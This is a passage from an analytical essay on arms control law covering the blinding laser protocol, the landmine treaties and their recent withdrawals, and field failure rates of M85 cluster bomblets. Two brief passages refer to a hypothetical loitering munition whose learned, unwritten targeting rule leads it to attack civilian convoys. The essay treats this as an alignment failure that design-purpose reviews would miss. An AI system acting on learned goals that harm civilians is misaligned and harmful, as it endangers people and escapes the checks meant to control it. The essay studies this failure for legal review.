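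That disagreement makes the memorandum look better. In 1988 Parks had to say what the law was, and specialists meeting three years later still could not agree on it. Someone who agreed with Parks about the law could still want to change it, but a weapons review offers no way to say that the law should change.

The chance for a ban came in 1993, when France asked for a conference to review the Convention, mainly so that states could strengthen its rules on landmines. Sweden insisted on leaving room for a new protocol. The parties were likely to decide by consensus, so one determined opponent could block a ban. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a ban and only the United States opposed any protocol. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said that the difficulties for legitimate lasers would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits", as Laser Focus World reported in *Vienna meeting sets ban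 on blinding laser weapons*.

Two weapons then made the subject harder to dismiss as science fiction. In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco displayed a portable laser, the ZM-87, at an arms fair in South-East Asia. The US Army was preparing to buy the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which soldiers would mount on an M16 rifle. The Army's own figures showed that the LCMS could burn a human retina from 3,000 feet (about 900 metres).

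In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser weapon programmes, five of them active, and later identified six more. By some estimates the Pentagon had spent over $400 million on such weapons without fully fielding any. In July fifty-one members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, asking him to support a ban. On 31 August the Army signed a $16.8 million contract for the first fifty LCMS units and some training versions. The next day Perry announced that his department prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and supported negotiations to ban them.

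Perry seems to have made his decision on policy grounds rather than on a new reading of the law. The Army had reviewed the LCMS a year earlier, in September 1994, and had repeated that using a laser against people was lawful even if it blinded them permanently. According to press reports that Human Rights Watch quotes, Perry found little enthusiasm among senior officers. Jan Lodal, a Pentagon policy official, said that "whether legal or not", blinding made many people uncomfortable and there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for it. Military value, which Parks had barely discussed, therefore helped settle the question.

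The conference opened in Vienna on 25 September and adopted the ban on 13 October. The talks on landmines broke down, so the laser protocol was the only one of the conference's two main tasks that delegates completed, according to SIPRI.

### What the Protocol prohibits

The new treaty, Protocol IV to the Convention, has four substantive articles. Article 1 of the United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) bans parties from using or transferring laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, even if blinding is only one of their purposes in combat. The ban protects only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye behind ordinary glasses or contact lenses.

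The word "specifically" came from Perry's policy, and delegates immediately disagreed over it. The American delegates said it covered any weapon that had blinding as one of its functions, even if it had others. The French understood it as "exclusively", which would have exempted any weapon with a second use, and the British preferred "primarily". The ICRC urged the delegates to write the American meaning into the text, and they did.

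Article 2 requires parties to take "all feasible precautions", including training their forces, to avoid permanently blinding people with all other military lasers. Most delegations would have accepted a simpler rule against using any laser to blind people as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States objected that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a rangefinder might face war crimes charges. Germany answered that delegates should worry about potential victims instead of potential war criminals. The compromise placed the duty on states.

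Article 3 exempts blinding as an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate laser use, including use against optical equipment. Doswald-Beck argues that this exemption cannot cover a laser aimed at someone with binoculars, because the beam passes through the lenses without damaging them and destroys the eye behind them, so the blinding is hardly incidental. That reading of Article 3 is sensible, but Article 1 still seems not to cover a weapon designed to blind only people looking through binoculars, because their vision is enhanced.

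Article 4 defines permanent blindness as irreversible, uncorrectable loss of vision that is seriously disabling, with no prospect of recovery. It equates serious disability with visual acuity below 20/200, measured using both eyes. A person with 20/200 vision must be 20 feet away to see what someone with normal sight can see from 200 feet. The United States had proposed 20/400, which would have required more severe vision loss for an injury to count.

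John Marshall, a specialist in laser injuries whom the ICRC brought to Vienna, advised against using any such figure. Acuity scores measure blur and suit diseases such as cataract, while a laser destroys patches of the retina. The scale also ignores the field of vision, so someone left with a narrow tunnel of clear sight could score well. Some delegations insisted on a number anyway so that they could tell whether a state had broken the rules, and one added that its weapons designers needed it. The Protocol also measures sight with both eyes together. During the 1991 Gulf War, an American soldier looking through a rangefinder with his left eye saw a red flash from an Iraqi bunker and lost the sight in that eye. Even if the loss was permanent, it would not count as blindness if his right eye was healthy.

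### What a test of design purpose catches and misses

Under Article 1, a reviewer has to find out what the designers meant the weapon to do. This is easy for the ZM-87, a 33-kilogram laser on a tripod, because Norinco's sales leaflet listed among its major applications to "injure or dizzy" the eyes of an enemy combatant. The company gave a range of two to three kilometres for injuring the naked eye and ten kilometres for dazzling. A reviewer who had read the leaflet would struggle to approve the weapon.

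The LCMS could also blind people permanently at long range, but its manufacturer described its main purpose as detecting and jamming optical and electronic sights. The Army's lawyers relied on this description in 1994 when they wrote that a future ban on weapons intended solely to blind would not affect the LCMS, because its effect on people was "ancillary". The final wording of Article 1 is stricter than the ban they imagined, since it also covers weapons with blinding as one function among several. But an army can still describe blinding as a side effect of attacking optics. Human Rights Watch could not see how the two weapons differed in effect, so a reviewer would have to distinguish them largely by how their documents described them.

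Dazzlers, which are meant to blind people only temporarily, are a harder case. The Royal Navy fitted one to warships in the early 1980s to make attacking pilots turn away, and later withdrew it. American forces used dazzlers in Iraq, and in August 2006 the US Army's legal journal, The Army Lawyer, published Jackson and Hutchinson's article "Lasers are Lawful Non-Lethal Weapons". Article 1 allows a dazzler if its designers intended only a temporary effect. But Bengt Anderberg and Myron Wolbarsht, two specialists quoted by Human Rights Watch, thought it almost impossible to dazzle someone in daylight without causing permanent damage. If they were right, an army could lawfully use a dazzler that it expected to blind some people permanently, subject to the duty to take precautions.

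The negotiators had considered wording that would have covered this. Sweden's draft of August 1994 prohibited using laser beams against people with the "intention or expected result" of seriously damaging their eyesight. Under that text, a reviewer would have had to consider the dazzler's expected effect on eyesight at 50 metres, regardless of its makers' intent. The general rule on unnecessary suffering also depends on a weapon's effects.

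The choice between purpose and expected results matters even more for an alignment failure. Nobody designed the loitering munition in the earlier example to attack civilian convoys, so it would pass a test of design purpose, and a reviewer would find no warning in honest design documents. A test of expected results would at least give the reviewer a reason to look further.

### Compliance since 1995

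As far as anyone outside their armed forces can tell, states have respected the ban well. The Pentagon announced in October 1995 that the Army had stopped the LCMS programme, although the treaty text arguably allowed it. Norinco appears to have withdrawn the ZM-87 from sale. The United Nations' *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* entered into force on 30 July 1998, and a status page for it lists 109 parties. According to United Nations treaty records, they include the United States, which attached an understanding to its consent. Crootof (2015) wrote in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that no party had ever violated the treaty and that no state had used permanently blinding lasers in armed conflict.

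The narrow definition partly explains this record. In a press release reprinted by the Acronym Institute as *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), the ICRC called the treaty the first ban since 1868 on a weapon not yet deployed on the battlefield. That is probably true only of lasers built specifically to blind. US military medical analysts thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured soldiers' eyes in the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s, and they had reports that Iraq had deliberately used tank rangefinders and other lasers to cause such injuries. A 1997 CIA document put Iranian eye casualties at more than 4,000. Even if the Protocol had existed then, it would not have banned rangefinders, and Iraq's critics would have had to rely on the vaguer duty to take precautions.

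The Protocol does not provide for inspections. Ten states wanted to ban production as well as use, but four refused, arguing that a production ban would need verification, which there was no time to negotiate. Austria proposed that parties consult each other about compliance problems, but this proposal also lapsed for lack of time.

A more recent incident shows how easily a laser can fall outside the rules. In February 2023 the Philippine Coast Guard accused a Chinese coast guard ship of using a laser to blind the crew of one of its vessels, the BRP *Malapascua*, according to Radio Free Asia's *Philippine Coast Guard says Chinese vessel blinded crew with laser* (2023). The blindness was reportedly temporary, which makes it hard to show that the laser was built to cause permanent harm. The two countries were also not at war. The negotiators in Vienna meant the Protocol to cover civil wars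 as well as wars between states, but did not adopt Austria's proposal to apply it in peacetime too. Some governments have chosen to apply it more widely. Australia, for example, declared that the Protocol applies "in all circumstances", according to the Dutch Treaty Database.

### The argument over autonomous weapons

Campaigners have since used the Protocol as a model for a ban on autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without further human intervention. The fullest statement of the case is *Precedent for Preemption*, which Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic wrote in 2015 for delegates to the Geneva talks on these weapons. It points out that states banned blinding lasers while they still disagreed about whether existing law covered them. Sweden said in 1994 that a general principle was not enough to reach a definite conclusion about a new weapon,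 and Human Rights Watch thinks the same applies to autonomous weapons.

The paper also answers the worry that a ban would hold back useful technology. Several governments raised this worry about lasers in 1995, yet armies went on using them to guide weapons and surgeons now routinely use them to correct eyesight. The paper's best argument is probably the one about proliferation. Experts at the ICRC's 1991 meeting estimated that rich countries would keep their lead in laser weapons for 20 or 30 years at most, after which their own soldiers would face these weapons. Autonomous weapons might spread too, since they need no expensive or rare materials.

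Crootof, a law professor, disagrees that the case of blinding lasers carries over to autonomous weapons. She combined her own study of past weapons bans with a similar one by Sean Watts and listed twelve conditions that make a ban more likely to succeed. Blinding lasers met many of them. States knew what they were giving up, the definition was narrow, and dazzlers could often do the same job. For autonomous weapons, she found that only the campaigners' energy clearly favoured a ban. Armed forces were already using some of these weapons, which can react faster than people and go where people would not survive. She also saw no agreed line between weapons already in service and the "fully" autonomous ones that campaigners wanted to ban. In a longer article, *The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof, 2015), she complained that nobody had yet offered a coherent legal definition of autonomy in weapons.

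Human Rights Watch had anticipated some of this. It accepted that blinding lasers would not have transformed warfare and that autonomous weapons might, but argued that the greater danger made a ban more urgent. Crootof replied that the paper did not address how these differences affect states' willingness to give the weapons up. She is right, and Human Rights Watch's own earlier work supports her. Its 1995 report argued at length that laser weapons had very limited military value, and Perry reversed American policy after finding that hardly any senior officers wanted them. He gave up little, whereas a defence minister who gave up autonomous weapons would have to overrule officers who are already using some of them.

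Some of Crootof's other conditions distinguish blinding lasers from autonomous weapons less well. She sees the difficulty of detecting violations as an obstacle to a ban on autonomous weapons, but the laser ban has no inspectors either, and outsiders cannot see what a laser's designer intended. The laser ban's clear definition also came partly from the negotiations, since France, Britain and the United States arrived in Vienna with three different readings of one adverb. And the United States seemed firmly opposed to a laser ban in January 1995, nine months before it was adopted.

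*To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, a guest post on the legal website Just Security, criticizes the laser ban itself. It finds it odd that the law forbids a laser designed to blind a soldier but allows one that burns him to death. The author also rejects the ICRC's claim that blind people can hardly work or live independently, and asks whether states should ban a technology because of the science and emotions of a particular period. Crootof also calls the distinction between blinding and killing "morally bizarre", though she thinks the availability of substitutes explains it. The objection is weaker against a ban on autonomous weapons, because campaigners object mainly to the lack of human control, not to a particular kind of injury.

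Crootof thinks states may agree to regulate weapons that they will not ban, and she would prefer a new framework treaty with separate protocols on subjects such as accountability and proliferation. Article 2 of the laser treaty is already a small example of such regulation. Its duty to take precautions applies to every military laser, whatever it was designed to do, including the useful ones that no state would give up.

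## Landmines: a weapon set off by its victim

The delegates who banned blinding lasers in Vienna in 1995 could not agree on landmines. They met again in 1996 and agreed on a treaty that set technical standards. Many governments thought the standards too weak, and in December 1997, 122 countries signed a separate treaty in Ottawa that bans antipersonnel mines outright. An antipersonnel mine is a small explosive charge that goes off when a person steps on it, comes near it or pulls a wire. Nobody decides to set it off at that moment, so the two treaties provide some experience in regulating a weapon that acts without a human decision.

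### How far a mine resembles an autonomous weapon

A soldier who lays a mine chooses the place and then leaves. The mine may explode decades later, and whoever is walking there becomes the target. The ICRC's *Basic Facts* describes mines as lying dormant until somebody triggers them, whether "a soldier, or a civilian, a friend or a foe". The loitering munition in the earlier example is similar in that an officer chooses the area and the time, but a sensor determines who gets hit.

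The comparison fails in other respects. A mine does not search or move, so an army can fence it off. Anyone can also write down the rule that triggers it, which is to explode under a certain weight. A reviewer knows without a test that such a mine will kill a farmer as readily as a soldier. The munition's rule about columns of vehicles came from training, and nobody had written it down.

A mine that kills a farmer has worked as built, although the army wanted to stop enemy soldiers. The designers knew that anyone heavy enough could set it off and accepted that, so "failure" is not quite the right word, even though the result resembles an alignment failure. A mine that is still live a year after its timer should have destroyed it has malfunctioned. The 1996 standards deal mainly with mines that malfunction or that nobody can find afterwards, while the Ottawa treaty deals with how mines are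 triggered.

### The 1996 standards

The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) rewrote its existing protocol on mines. *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (usually called Amended Protocol II) leaves antipersonnel mines lawful but attaches conditions, and a Technical Annex gives the figures for them.

Metal detectors barely respond to a mine made almost entirely of plastic, so every antipersonnel mine must now return a signal at least as strong as that from a single 8-gramme piece of iron.

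Others limit how long a mine stays dangerous. Armies may lay long-lasting mines by hand only inside a marked and monitored area, with a fence or other barrier to keep civilians out, and they must normally clear the mines before they leave. Outside such areas, and whenever aircraft or artillery scatter the mines, each mine needs a self-destruct mechanism and a back-up that makes it inert, such as a battery that runs down. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

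Suppose an air force scatters 10,000 mines that only just meet the standard. Up to 1,000 may still be live after 30 days, and up to 10 after 120 days. This requires the back-up to disable 99 of every 100 mines that fail to self-destruct. The 990 or so mines it disables will no longer explode underfoot, but they still contain explosive, and a clearance team cannot tell them from live ones by looking. For the first days nearly all 10,000 mines are live, and the standard does not protect a child who walks among them.

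A reviewer can apply a rule like this fairly easily, by comparing the manufacturer's test results with two percentages. The Protocol requires states to design and build mines that meet the percentages, but it doesn't provide for inspections or require anyone to measure how the mines perform in the field. This later proved a serious weakness of similar figures for cluster munitions. Governments can also claim to do much better than the standard. In 2020 American officials put the chance that one of their antipersonnel mines would still be active after its set period at 6 in a million, according to The Washington Times (2020). At that rate, the expected number of active mines in 10,000 would be 0.06, compared with the 10 that the Protocol allows after 120 days.

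The Protocol also gave governments that could not comply immediately up to nine years to meet the main technical requirements for their older mines.

### Why the campaign left the consensus forum

CCW parties decide by consensus, so governments that wanted to keep their mines could limit what the others agreed to. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) recounts how Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed them. In October 1996 he hosted a conference of 50 states and 24 observers in Ottawa, and at the end he invited governments to return in fourteen months to sign a finished ban. Like-minded small and middle powers then worked on the text with campaigners, chiefly the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The treaty entered into force on 1 March 1999, faster than any earlier multilateral arms treaty. Some campaigners now want to use the same process for autonomous weapons.

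The Ottawa treaty's drawback was that the governments whose mines mattered most could stay out of it. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but all three accepted the weaker Amended Protocol II, which therefore binds some large armies that the Ottawa treaty does not.

Unlike the opponents of blinding lasers, Axworthy's supporters had evidence from decades of injuries, mostly to civilians who stepped on a mine after the fighting had ended. The treaty's preamble, reprinted in the National Academies' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*, describes mines as killing or maiming "hundreds of people every week". In 1993 American government experts estimated that armies and armed groups had laid more than 65 million antipersonnel mines in fifteen years, according to the first Landmine Monitor report. The Nobel Committee, which gave the campaign its Peace Prize in 1997, thought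 more than 100 million were probably in the ground. Both figures are rough because nobody had counted the mines.

The law weighs civilian harm against military advantage, so the ICRC's *Anti-Personnel Landmines* examined what armies had gained from mines in wars since 1940. It concluded that armies and insurgents had rarely used them in line with international law, and that the mines had little or no effect on the outcome of hostilities. Senior commanders from several countries unanimously endorsed these conclusions at a meeting in Geneva in February 1996. Eight years later, ten serving and retired officers from eight countries, including Ukraine and the United States, reviewed the study. According to the ICRC document recording their view, the use of antipersonnel mines is not justifiable under any circumstances.

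The finding about legality is more useful for weapons reviews. A reviewer who assumes that troops will mark the minefield, map it and clear it afterwards can approve almost any mine. But if armies have rarely done this in fifty years, marking and mapping are not part of the weapon's "normal or expected use", even if the manual requires them.

The finding about military value is weaker. Few weapons decide a war on their own, so many useful weapons would also have "little or no effect on the outcome". A minefield that holds up an attack for six hours can matter a lot to the unit behind it. The ICRC was also campaigning for a ban at the time, and the second group of officers met at a summit on ridding the world of mines, so neither panel was likely to include many officers who disagreed.

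Data from the Gulf War of 1991 did not settle the question either. American forces used about 118,000 mines in that war, all of them self-destructing, according to POGO, an American watchdog group that summarised figures from Congress's auditors. The auditors' own report, GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), has a section headed with the conclusion that the effect of these mines "Is Unknown". This does not show that they had no effect, but the military might have been expected to know what they achieved, since it had used so many and wanted to keep them. In its reply, the Department of Defense complained of factual inaccuracies and speculation in the draft.

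### What the Ottawa treaty bans

Under the Ottawa treaty, an antipersonnel mine is one designed to go off when a person touches it or comes near it, and able to disable, wound or kill. The treaty has no exception for reliable mines. Even a mine that always destroyed itself on schedule would be illegal, because a person's presence sets it off. Each party undertakes "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer such mines. It has four years to destroy its stocks and ten to clear its minefields, though the other parties can extend the clearance deadline.

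Amended Protocol II has almost the same definition but adds the word "primarily", so it covers mines "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person. As with "specifically" in the laser treaty, governments worried that the adverb created a loophole. A manufacturer could claim that a mine that reacted to both people and vehicles was primarily for vehicles. Austria declared in 1998, in a statement held in the Dutch Treaty Database, that the word was meant only to show that an antivehicle mine does not become an antipersonnel mine merely because it has an anti-handling device, which sets the mine off when someone tampers with it.

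The Ottawa negotiators dropped "primarily" and wrote that exception into the text. The exception covers devices that react when somebody tampers with the mine or "otherwise intentionally" disturbs it. A person who stumbles over a mine in long grass has not disturbed it intentionally, so a device sensitive enough to kill that person seems to fall outside the exception. The parties have never fully agreed on this.

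The two treaties sort the same equipment differently:

| Weapon | Amended Protocol II | Ottawa treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure mine that detectors cannot find | Unlawful, once any postponement has ended | Unlawful |
| Detectable pressure mine with no self-destruction | Lawful inside a marked and guarded area | Unlawful |
| Scattered antipersonnel mine that self-destructs | Lawful if it meets the percentages | Unlawful |
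| Antivehicle mine with an anti-handling device | Lawful, with restrictions | Outside the ban |
| Directional charge with a tripwire | Lawful without fencing for up to 72 hours, close to the unit that placed it | Unlawful |
| The same charge, fired by a soldier with a switch | Lawful, with general restrictions | Outside the ban |

The weapons in the last two rows have identical explosives and fragments and differ only in how they are fired. Like the test in the laser treaty, this is a test of design, but it is easier to apply because a reviewer can take the fuze apart and see what sets it off, without having to find out what the designers intended.

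Software makes it harder to tell whether a weapon is a mine. The US Army's Spider is a set of small grenade launchers with tripwires, connected to a remote operator. When someone trips a wire, the operator gets a signal and decides whether to fire. Because a soldier makes that decision, Spider falls outside the Ottawa Convention's definition of an antipersonnel mine. But the original design also had a "battlefield override", a setting that let the tripwires fire the grenades directly. With the override on, the same hardware was an antipersonnel mine. The Army later dropped the feature, but a reviewer who had examined only the launchers and wires of the original design would have missed the override.

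Requiring a human decision does not guarantee a good one either. A Spider operator who cannot see the ground knows only that something has pulled a wire. Having a person press the button satisfies the treaty, even if that person knows little more than an ordinary mine's fuze would have detected.

### Results since 1999

Ninety-four countries have finished destroying their stockpiles, more than 55 million mines in all, according to Global Rift, which cites the campaign's annual report, Landmine Monitor 2026. Thirty-two parties have cleared every minefield they knew of, most recently Croatia in March 2026. The number of states with land contaminated by antipersonnel mines fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 by 2024. The UN human rights office, which also counts territories, put the number at at least 58 in June 2026, according to Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026).

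The first Landmine Monitor reported that Angola, Guinea-Bissau and Senegal apparently used mines in 1998, after they had signed the treaty but before it was in force.

Casualties have risen recently. Landmine Monitor 2026 recorded 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020, and about 84 per cent of them were civilians, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). At least 1,955 people died, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026). The total is about 133 people a week, probably fewer than in the mid-1990s, when the treaty's drafters wrote of hundreds. But that earlier figure was an estimate, and the Monitor counts only cases its researchers can document.

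The Monitor's total also includes people hurt by shells, submunitions and other explosives left over from fighting, so it does not measure the harm from antipersonnel mines alone. Just over half of the casualties in 2025 were in two countries that have not joined the treaty. Myanmar, where both sides in a civil war lay mines, had 1,891. Syria had 1,602, over 50 per cent more than the year before, largely because people were returning home after the fall of the Assad government. Syria's figures show that mines can harm people long after the decision to lay them, but they are weak evidence of whether the ban works among the states that accepted it.

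### The withdrawals

Five European countries have left the treaty, the most to leave any humanitarian disarmament treaty (Abramson 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). In March 2025, ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving, and Finland's prime minister followed in April. All five gave formal notice between 27 June and 20 August, which started a six-month wait. The three Baltic states were out by the end of December. Finland left early in 2026, and Poland's withdrawal took effect on 20 February. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to make mines again.

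All five border Russia or lie close to it, and they gave its full-scale invasion of Ukraine as their reason. Russia never joined the treaty and has used mines in Ukraine on a very large scale. A small country that expects to face a larger army has an interest in weapons that slow an attack and need few soldiers.

At the parties' annual meeting in Geneva in December 2025, some delegations acknowledged these fears. Others answered that mines are indiscriminate and that no claimed military use could outweigh the harm. The final report expressed "regret" and called the withdrawals a setback to efforts to bring more states into the treaty. New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, considered this wording too weak. Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense* (2025) adds that clearing newly laid mines can take decades. The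 withdrawing countries would be mining their own land, and most of the victims would be their own people.

The critics' argument about harm is well supported. Their argument that mines have little military value is weaker than it was, because it rests on studies that predate the war in Ukraine. Russian minefields held up Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023, which suggests that mines can make a military difference. But those fields mixed antipersonnel mines with antivehicle mines, which the treaty allows, so they do not show how much the banned kind contributed. The five governments would need to know this, and they do not seem to have published any evidence on it.

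The withdrawals changed the law for weapons reviewers in these five countries, all of which remain parties to Amended Protocol II. Before 20 February 2026, a Polish reviewer had to reject any antipersonnel mine. Since then, the reviewer can approve an unchanged design if detectors can find the mine and either it self-destructs or troops lay it in a guarded and marked area.

### Ukraine's suspension

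Ukraine could not leave in the same way. Under the treaty, if a party is in an armed conflict when its six-month notice period ends, its withdrawal takes effect only after the conflict is over. In July 2025 Ukraine instead told the other parties that it had decided to "suspend the operation" of the treaty. Its foreign ministry argues that Russia has used antipersonnel mines extensively since 2014, and that this has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor".

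The other parties rejected Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty, affirming in their final report in December that it does not allow suspension. Landmine Monitor (2025) also calls the attempt unlawful. They have the stronger legal argument, since the drafters wrote "never under any circumstances" and expressly ruled out leaving in the middle of a war. Ukraine's complaint is about fairness, and the treaty offers no remedy for that because its drafters deliberately bound each party whether or not its enemy had joined.

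The Monitor's 2026 edition lists Ukraine, Russia, Myanmar, Iran and North Korea as recent users of antipersonnel mines. Of the five, only Ukraine is a party to the treaty. In late 2024 the United States announced it would supply Ukraine with mines. Almost a quarter of Ukraine's territory may already be contaminated with mines and other unexploded weapons.

### American policy since December 2025

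The Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, counts seven American landmine policies since 1996. American practice changed less than the policies did. According to Abramson, the United States had produced no new antipersonnel mines for decades and had used them in only one incident since the Gulf War, in Afghanistan in 2002. President Biden's 2022 policy ruled out their use except on the Korean Peninsula.

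On 2 December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ended that policy and ordered a new one within 90 days. In his memo he calls mines a "force multiplier" that delays enemies and steers them towards American firepower, but he cites no studies. Under an interim policy attached to the memo (Department of War, 2025), regional commanders may authorise mines anywhere in the world in major contingencies or "other exceptional circumstances". The Pentagon does not appear to have published a final version.

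The policy relies on the approach of 1996 and in some respects goes further. American forces may use only mines that self-destruct and have a back-up, whether the mines are laid by hand or scattered. Designers must set the mines to self-destruct within 30 days. The policy also requires regular checks that these mechanisms work reliably in stored mines, which the Protocol does not. It concludes that mines which "reliably" self-destruct appropriately reduce the risk to civilians. That may be true of the months after a battle, but self-destruction does not protect civilians who enter the minefield before it happens.

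The policy also encourages the services to buy systems that soldiers can activate remotely when a threat appears and switch off when it has passed. Whether the Ottawa treaty would ban such a system depends on what "activate" means. If a soldier fires each charge, the treaty would allow it, as it allows Spider. If the soldier only arms the field and a footstep sets off the charge, the system is a banned antipersonnel mine, even though it can be switched off.

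In March 2026, photographs from Iran appeared to show American BLU-91/B antivehicle mines near villages. Aircraft drop these mines using the Gator system, which can also scatter antipersonnel mines. CBS News could not verify the images, and US Central Command declined to comment. In a letter to Hegseth, *US use of air-dropped landmine systems in Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch asked whether antipersonnel mines had also been dropped and how the Pentagon judges the legality of such systems where civilians may be present. The United States has not joined the Ottawa treaty, which would not cover the mines in the photographs anyway because they are designed to be set off by vehicles. Richard Weir of Human Rights Watch told CBS that they can also explode when their self-destruction timer runs out, with nobody checking who is nearby.

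## Cluster munitions: when test results did not hold in the field

Cluster munitions are shells, rockets and bombs that open in the air and scatter smaller explosive charges, called submunitions or bomblets, over a wide area. Some bomblets fail to explode and lie on the ground until somebody disturbs them, so they go on killing people after a war, like the mines that the Ottawa treaty bans. According to the United Nations' *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, a commentary on the 2008 treaty of that name, governments that wanted to keep the weapons proposed reliability requirements, such as a failure rate below 1 per cent, instead of a ban.

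Their best example was the M85, an Israeli bomblet with a self-destruct fuze, whose makers and owners put its failure rate at about 1 per cent or less. Israel used it in southern Lebanon in 2006, and King, Dullum and Østern (2007) found in *M85* that about 10 per cent had failed. King is a former British Army bomb disposal officer, Dullum was a scientist at Norway's defence research institute, and Østern advised on policy at Norwegian People's Aid, the mine clearance organisation that published their report.

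### How the M85 works

The artillery shells that Israel fired into Lebanon each held 49 M85 bomblets weighing 292 grams apiece. A time fuze opens the shell 400 to 600 metres above the ground, and the shell's spin throws most of the bomblets outwards. Each bomblet arms itself as it falls. It trails a ribbon, whose drag unscrews the firing pin, and the spin then pushes a slide across until the detonator sits under the pin. When the bomblet lands, the pin drops onto the detonator. If that doesn't set it off, a slow-burning powder that ignited during arming should do so a few seconds later.

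This self-destruct mechanism works only if the bomblet has armed, and it uses the same detonator as the main fuze, so one faulty part can make both fail.

British forces fired 102,802 M85 submunitions in southern Iraq in 2003. Their commanders assumed that 0.74 per cent would fail, which would have left about 760 duds. Knut Furunes, a military bomb disposal expert who worked there, remembered usually finding two or three duds per shell and sometimes four. At that rate there would have been 4,000 to 8,000 duds in total. But clearance teams had not kept systematic records, so nobody could turn his recollection into a reliable figure.

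### The tests in Norway

Norway owned the M85 bomblet under a German name. In 2004 its government told other states that it accepted a failure rate of no more than 1 per cent, whatever the terrain or climate. The media then reported that Britain's M85s had failed at a rate of 2.3 per cent in tests, and it emerged that the rate for Norway's own was 2.04 per cent. Norway's defence minister ordered new tests.

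In autumn 2006, gunners fired 192 shells onto a flat field of sand and gravel at Hjerkinn, in the Norwegian mountains. Acoustic and optical sensors recorded each detonation, and teams searched for the duds. Of the 9,408 bomblets, 104 (1.11 per cent) failed. The failure rate was 0.92 per cent (58 of 6,272) with the smaller of two propellant charges and 1.47 per cent (46 of 3,136) with the larger. The same bomblet passed or failed a 1 per cent limit depending on the charge. A tester could have brought the average under the limit by firing more shells with the smaller charge.

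King and colleagues consider these tests among the most rigorous for collecting data accurately, but the self-destruct mechanism was hardly tested. On hard gravel, nearly every armed bomblet exploded on impact, so only 35 mechanisms had to work, and 26 did. Without the mechanism, which supposedly made the M85 acceptable, the failure rate would have been only about a quarter of a percentage point higher, at 1.38 per cent.

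### Counting duds in Lebanon

Israel did not release figures for the M85s it had fired, so the researchers reconstructed them site by site. A clearance team searched the surface, then used detectors to check to a depth of 20 centimetres, and recorded the position and condition of each dud. To find out how many bomblets had landed, the researchers counted the shells, which leave behind an empty casing, a base unit and often a crater, and multiplied by the 49 bomblets in each shell. They had good enough evidence to calculate a failure rate at three of the six sites they studied in detail.

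| Site | Shells that opened normally | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBU 804, near Aytarun | At most 4 | At most 196 | At least 19 | At least 9.6% |
| CBU 805, near Aytarun | 3 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| CBU 601 Alpha, Bafliyah | 1 | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

In total, 42 of 392 bomblets were duds, or 10.7 per cent. The count leaves out shells that hit the ground unopened or opened too low, because those faults don't show how reliable the bomblet is. Three such shells at Bafliyah left another 43 duds, which were just as dangerous to the people living there.

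At the other three sites, the researchers could not establish how many shells had landed, so they worked backwards from the number of duds. At one site, film showed about 20 duds in a square 50 metres across. If the failure rate were 1 per cent, about 40 shells would have had to hit that spot, and there was no sign of nearly that many.

If six guns fire one shell each, they scatter 294 bomblets. At the claimed failure rate of 1 per cent, about three remain unexploded on the ground, and at the rate found in Lebanon, about 29 do. An officer who relied on the claimed rate when weighing expected civilian harm against military advantage would underestimate the later harm from unexploded bomblets by a factor of ten. The claimed rate may also have changed how soldiers behaved. King and colleagues cite a Human Rights Watch finding that it "lulled" British forces in Iraq into using the M85 with less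 care.

Even the claimed failure rate of one per cent would leave many duds after heavy use. The UN-supported mine action centre in southern Lebanon put the total number of bomblets of all types at around four million, based on Israeli media reports, and one per cent of that is 40,000.

### Why the results differed

King and colleagues describe the ground at these sites as mostly stony or hard, and consider the conditions in Lebanon favourable to the M85. Soft ground and vegetation can cushion a bomblet so that its fuze does not fire, but that explanation doesn't fit these sites well.

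Spin is another possible explanation. In Norway, failures increased when the shell spun faster than about 160 revolutions per second. As the bomblets leave the shell, one can scrape against the next and crush the slot the slide moves in. Israel has guns with longer barrels than Norway's, which can fire the shells faster and so with more spin, but the researchers did not know which propellant charges the Israeli crews had used.

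The condition of the duds suggests that crushed slots were not the only cause of failure. In Norway only 9 of the 104 duds were armed, while in Lebanon about half were. As a share of all bomblets fired, unarmed duds rose from about 1 per cent to 5 per cent, and armed duds from 0.1 per cent to 5 per cent. A crushed slot stops a bomblet from arming, so it cannot explain the rise in armed duds. Faulty detonators or powder could, and the powder in these delays deteriorates with age. The bomblets in Lebanon dated from 1990 and were nearly twice as old as those in the Norwegian tests. King and colleagues doubt that the age difference had much effect, but their figures suggest that age, or a bad batch, deserves more weight. If so, a test on fairly new ammunition is weak evidence of how reliable a stockpile will be when an army may keep it for decades.

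### Objections to the count

The most serious problem is that clearance organisations listed places where somebody had found duds, so a shell whose bomblets all exploded would never have entered the sample. King and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which means that 10 per cent may overstate the average for all the M85s fired into Lebanon. The firm figures also come from only eight shells. At another site, the Mines Advisory Group, a British clearance charity, estimated a dud rate of 1.5 to 3 per cent after a partial search, although it expected a fuller search to find more duds.

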